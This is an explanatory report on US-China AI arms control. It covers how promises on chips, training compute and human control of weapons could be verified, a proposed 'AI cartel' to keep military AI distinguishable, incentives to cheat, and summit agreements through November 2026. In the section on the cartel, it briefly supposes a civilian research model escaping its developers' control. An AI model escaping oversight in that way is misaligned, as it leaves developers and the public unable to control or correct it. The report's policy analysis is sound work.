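| Promise | What the other country would have to observe | What this could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Own no more than an agreed number of AI chips | Chip factories, sales and data centers, including rented ones abroad | Supply routes and the location of military computing |
| Train no model above an agreed size | Records of what the chips were computing | Training methods and plans for new models |
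| Test every model for dangerous abilities | The model, or results from a tester both countries trust | Weights, or flaws that an enemy could exploit |
| Keep a human in control of a weapon | The weapon's software and how crews use it | How fast the weapon reacts and how to defeat it |

Cold War negotiators reduced this problem by choosing promises that were easy to check. The 1972 agreement on strategic missiles limited launchers, because satellites could count silos. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived outside the gates of a Soviet factory at Votkinsk and checked what came out, without having to see how the factory made its missiles.

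An equivalent for AI might be a tamper-proof device that reports how much computing a training run used, but not what the model learned. Both governments would have to trust the device, but Chinese officials might suspect that an American one was a spying tool, and American officials might suspect that China had found a way to falsify its reports.

A limit on computing would also go out of date. If training methods keep improving at their past rate, the governments would have to lower the limit from 10²⁷ operations to about 1.25 × 10²⁶ within two years to keep prohibiting the same model. Inspectors would then have to check more data centers, including smaller ones.

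### The AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe would therefore stop trying to limit AI itself. They compare it to the internal combustion engine, which changed many weapons but is not itself a weapon. They propose an "AI cartel", a coalition of leading states and companies that would agree on standards to keep military AI recognizably different from civilian AI. Military systems might have to use distinct hardware, carry a watermark that others can verify, or follow particular safety protocols.

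For example, the members might agree that military drones must contain a type of control chip that civilian drones never use. An inspector at a civilian factory could then check for the chip without reading the company's code. If military drones stayed distinguishable from civilian ones, governments could count them and perhaps later agree to limit them.

Vaynman and Volpe expect companies that join to earn higher prices from governments, avoid exclusion from lucrative markets and get public help with the cost of complying. The collection's editors think the proposal replaces a technically intractable problem with a politically difficult one.

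The political challenge is large, because armed forces often benefit from concealment. A marker that lets an inspector identify a military drone might also help an enemy find it. A state that planned a surprise attack would have good reason to omit the marker, and might be able to load military software onto civilian drones when war began.

The cartel would also address some of the five problems much better than others. It could make drones and vehicles easier to count, which would reduce some of the fear behind an arms race. It would do little about a cyber weapon, which runs on ordinary computers, or about a civilian research model that escaped its developers' control. Since it would regulate how armies use AI, it would not slow the development of AGI.

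### Whether China would cheat or catch up

Skeptics of agreements fear that China would sign a limit on AI development, secretly continue the work, and use the talks to learn from American experts. The Soviet biological weapons program shows that this fear is reasonable. Chinese officials have the same reason to worry about the United States, which also has secret laboratories and large military budgets.

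Cheating is a bigger problem for some agreements than for others. A country would gain almost nothing by secretly breaking a promise to warn its rival about an escaped AI, and it would endanger itself by breaking a promise not to let machines make nuclear launch decisions. It would have more reason to break a promise to limit AI training, because a secret training run might let it develop AGI first.

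Even imperfect inspections could discourage such a run. Suppose China declared 500 data centers and was cheating at ten of them. Inspectors who visited 50 at random would have about a 65 percent chance of visiting at least one of the ten. But they would have to recognize the forbidden work once there, and they would never visit undeclared data centers.

Whether an agreement helps China catch up depends on its terms. Suppose Chinese laboratories are six months behind. If both countries halved their pace, China would need a year to reach the present American level, so the lead would last longer. If American laboratories instead stopped where they are and China could advance to the same level, the lead would disappear in six months. A slower pace gives spies more time to copy American methods, so a mutual slowdown would protect the lead only if security were good.

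CNAS (2026) advises American policymakers to pursue diplomacy without aiding China's AI development, and to reject both "unmanaged competition" and "unrealistic cooperation". It describes four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, or both have it. Promises are probably easiest to make in the first phase, while neither country knows who will win. A country that believed it was weeks from AGI would have much more to gain by breaking them. CNAS cautions that the phases may blur together, in which case neither government would know when its rival's incentives had changed.

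These replies best support agreements on warnings, communication and human control of nuclear weapons, but those agreements would do the least to slow the race. An agreement that slowed it would need intrusive inspections, which both governments have the most reason to resist.

In March 2026, Predd and colleagues sought common ground between the two sides of the AGI debate. They argue that their two prerequisites for benefiting from AI, meaningful human control and stability between rival powers, depend on each other. Governments on the brink of war are unlikely to delay a useful military system to ensure people can control it, and a promise between leaders offers little protection if their automated forces can start a fight before the leaders know about it. People who mainly fear China therefore have a reason to care about control of AI, and people who mainly fear AI have a reason to care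 about relations with China. This common ground is useful, but it doesn't establish how much stability is enough or which country should make concessions to get it.

### What the two governments had agreed by late 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Late that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons, as AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* recounts. Official talks then lapsed until 2026. According to CNAS, President Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and ordered a channel for further talks.

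In September the two governments held what China's Commerce Ministry called their first dialogue on AI under the trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Putting AI under the trade talks gave it the attention of senior officials but also meant a dispute over tariffs could interrupt work on safety.

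Xi made a state visit to Washington later that month. The two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round due in November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the same terms as the White House statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), except that the Chinese government referred to "AI" and the White House to "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed on the American term.

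The incident channel resembles the back channel that players in the Robot Insurgency exercise wanted. It will be useful only if someone answers, and in February 2023 China declined a call from the US defense secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The announced terms of the dialogue commit the two governments only to exchanging views. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had urged them to go further by defining urgent safety concerns, sharing research and discussing the pace of the most advanced AI.

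The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They still agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it.

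Bessent gave more detail the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. He also described the agreement as covering only "major" military actions. The difference matters because some ships already carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and a rule about every military decision would forbid that. Either version would be hard to verify, because an officer who approves each of a machine's recommendations within two seconds is involved in the decision but may have no real control over it.

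The agreement did not end the competition over chips. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese users can rent in foreign data centers. Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, which it could still buy, because it was trying to build its own. Chinese-made chips could make a future agreement harder to check, since American officials can count the chips they license for export but not the ones that Chinese factories make. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the disputes over chips and export controls as unresolved. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
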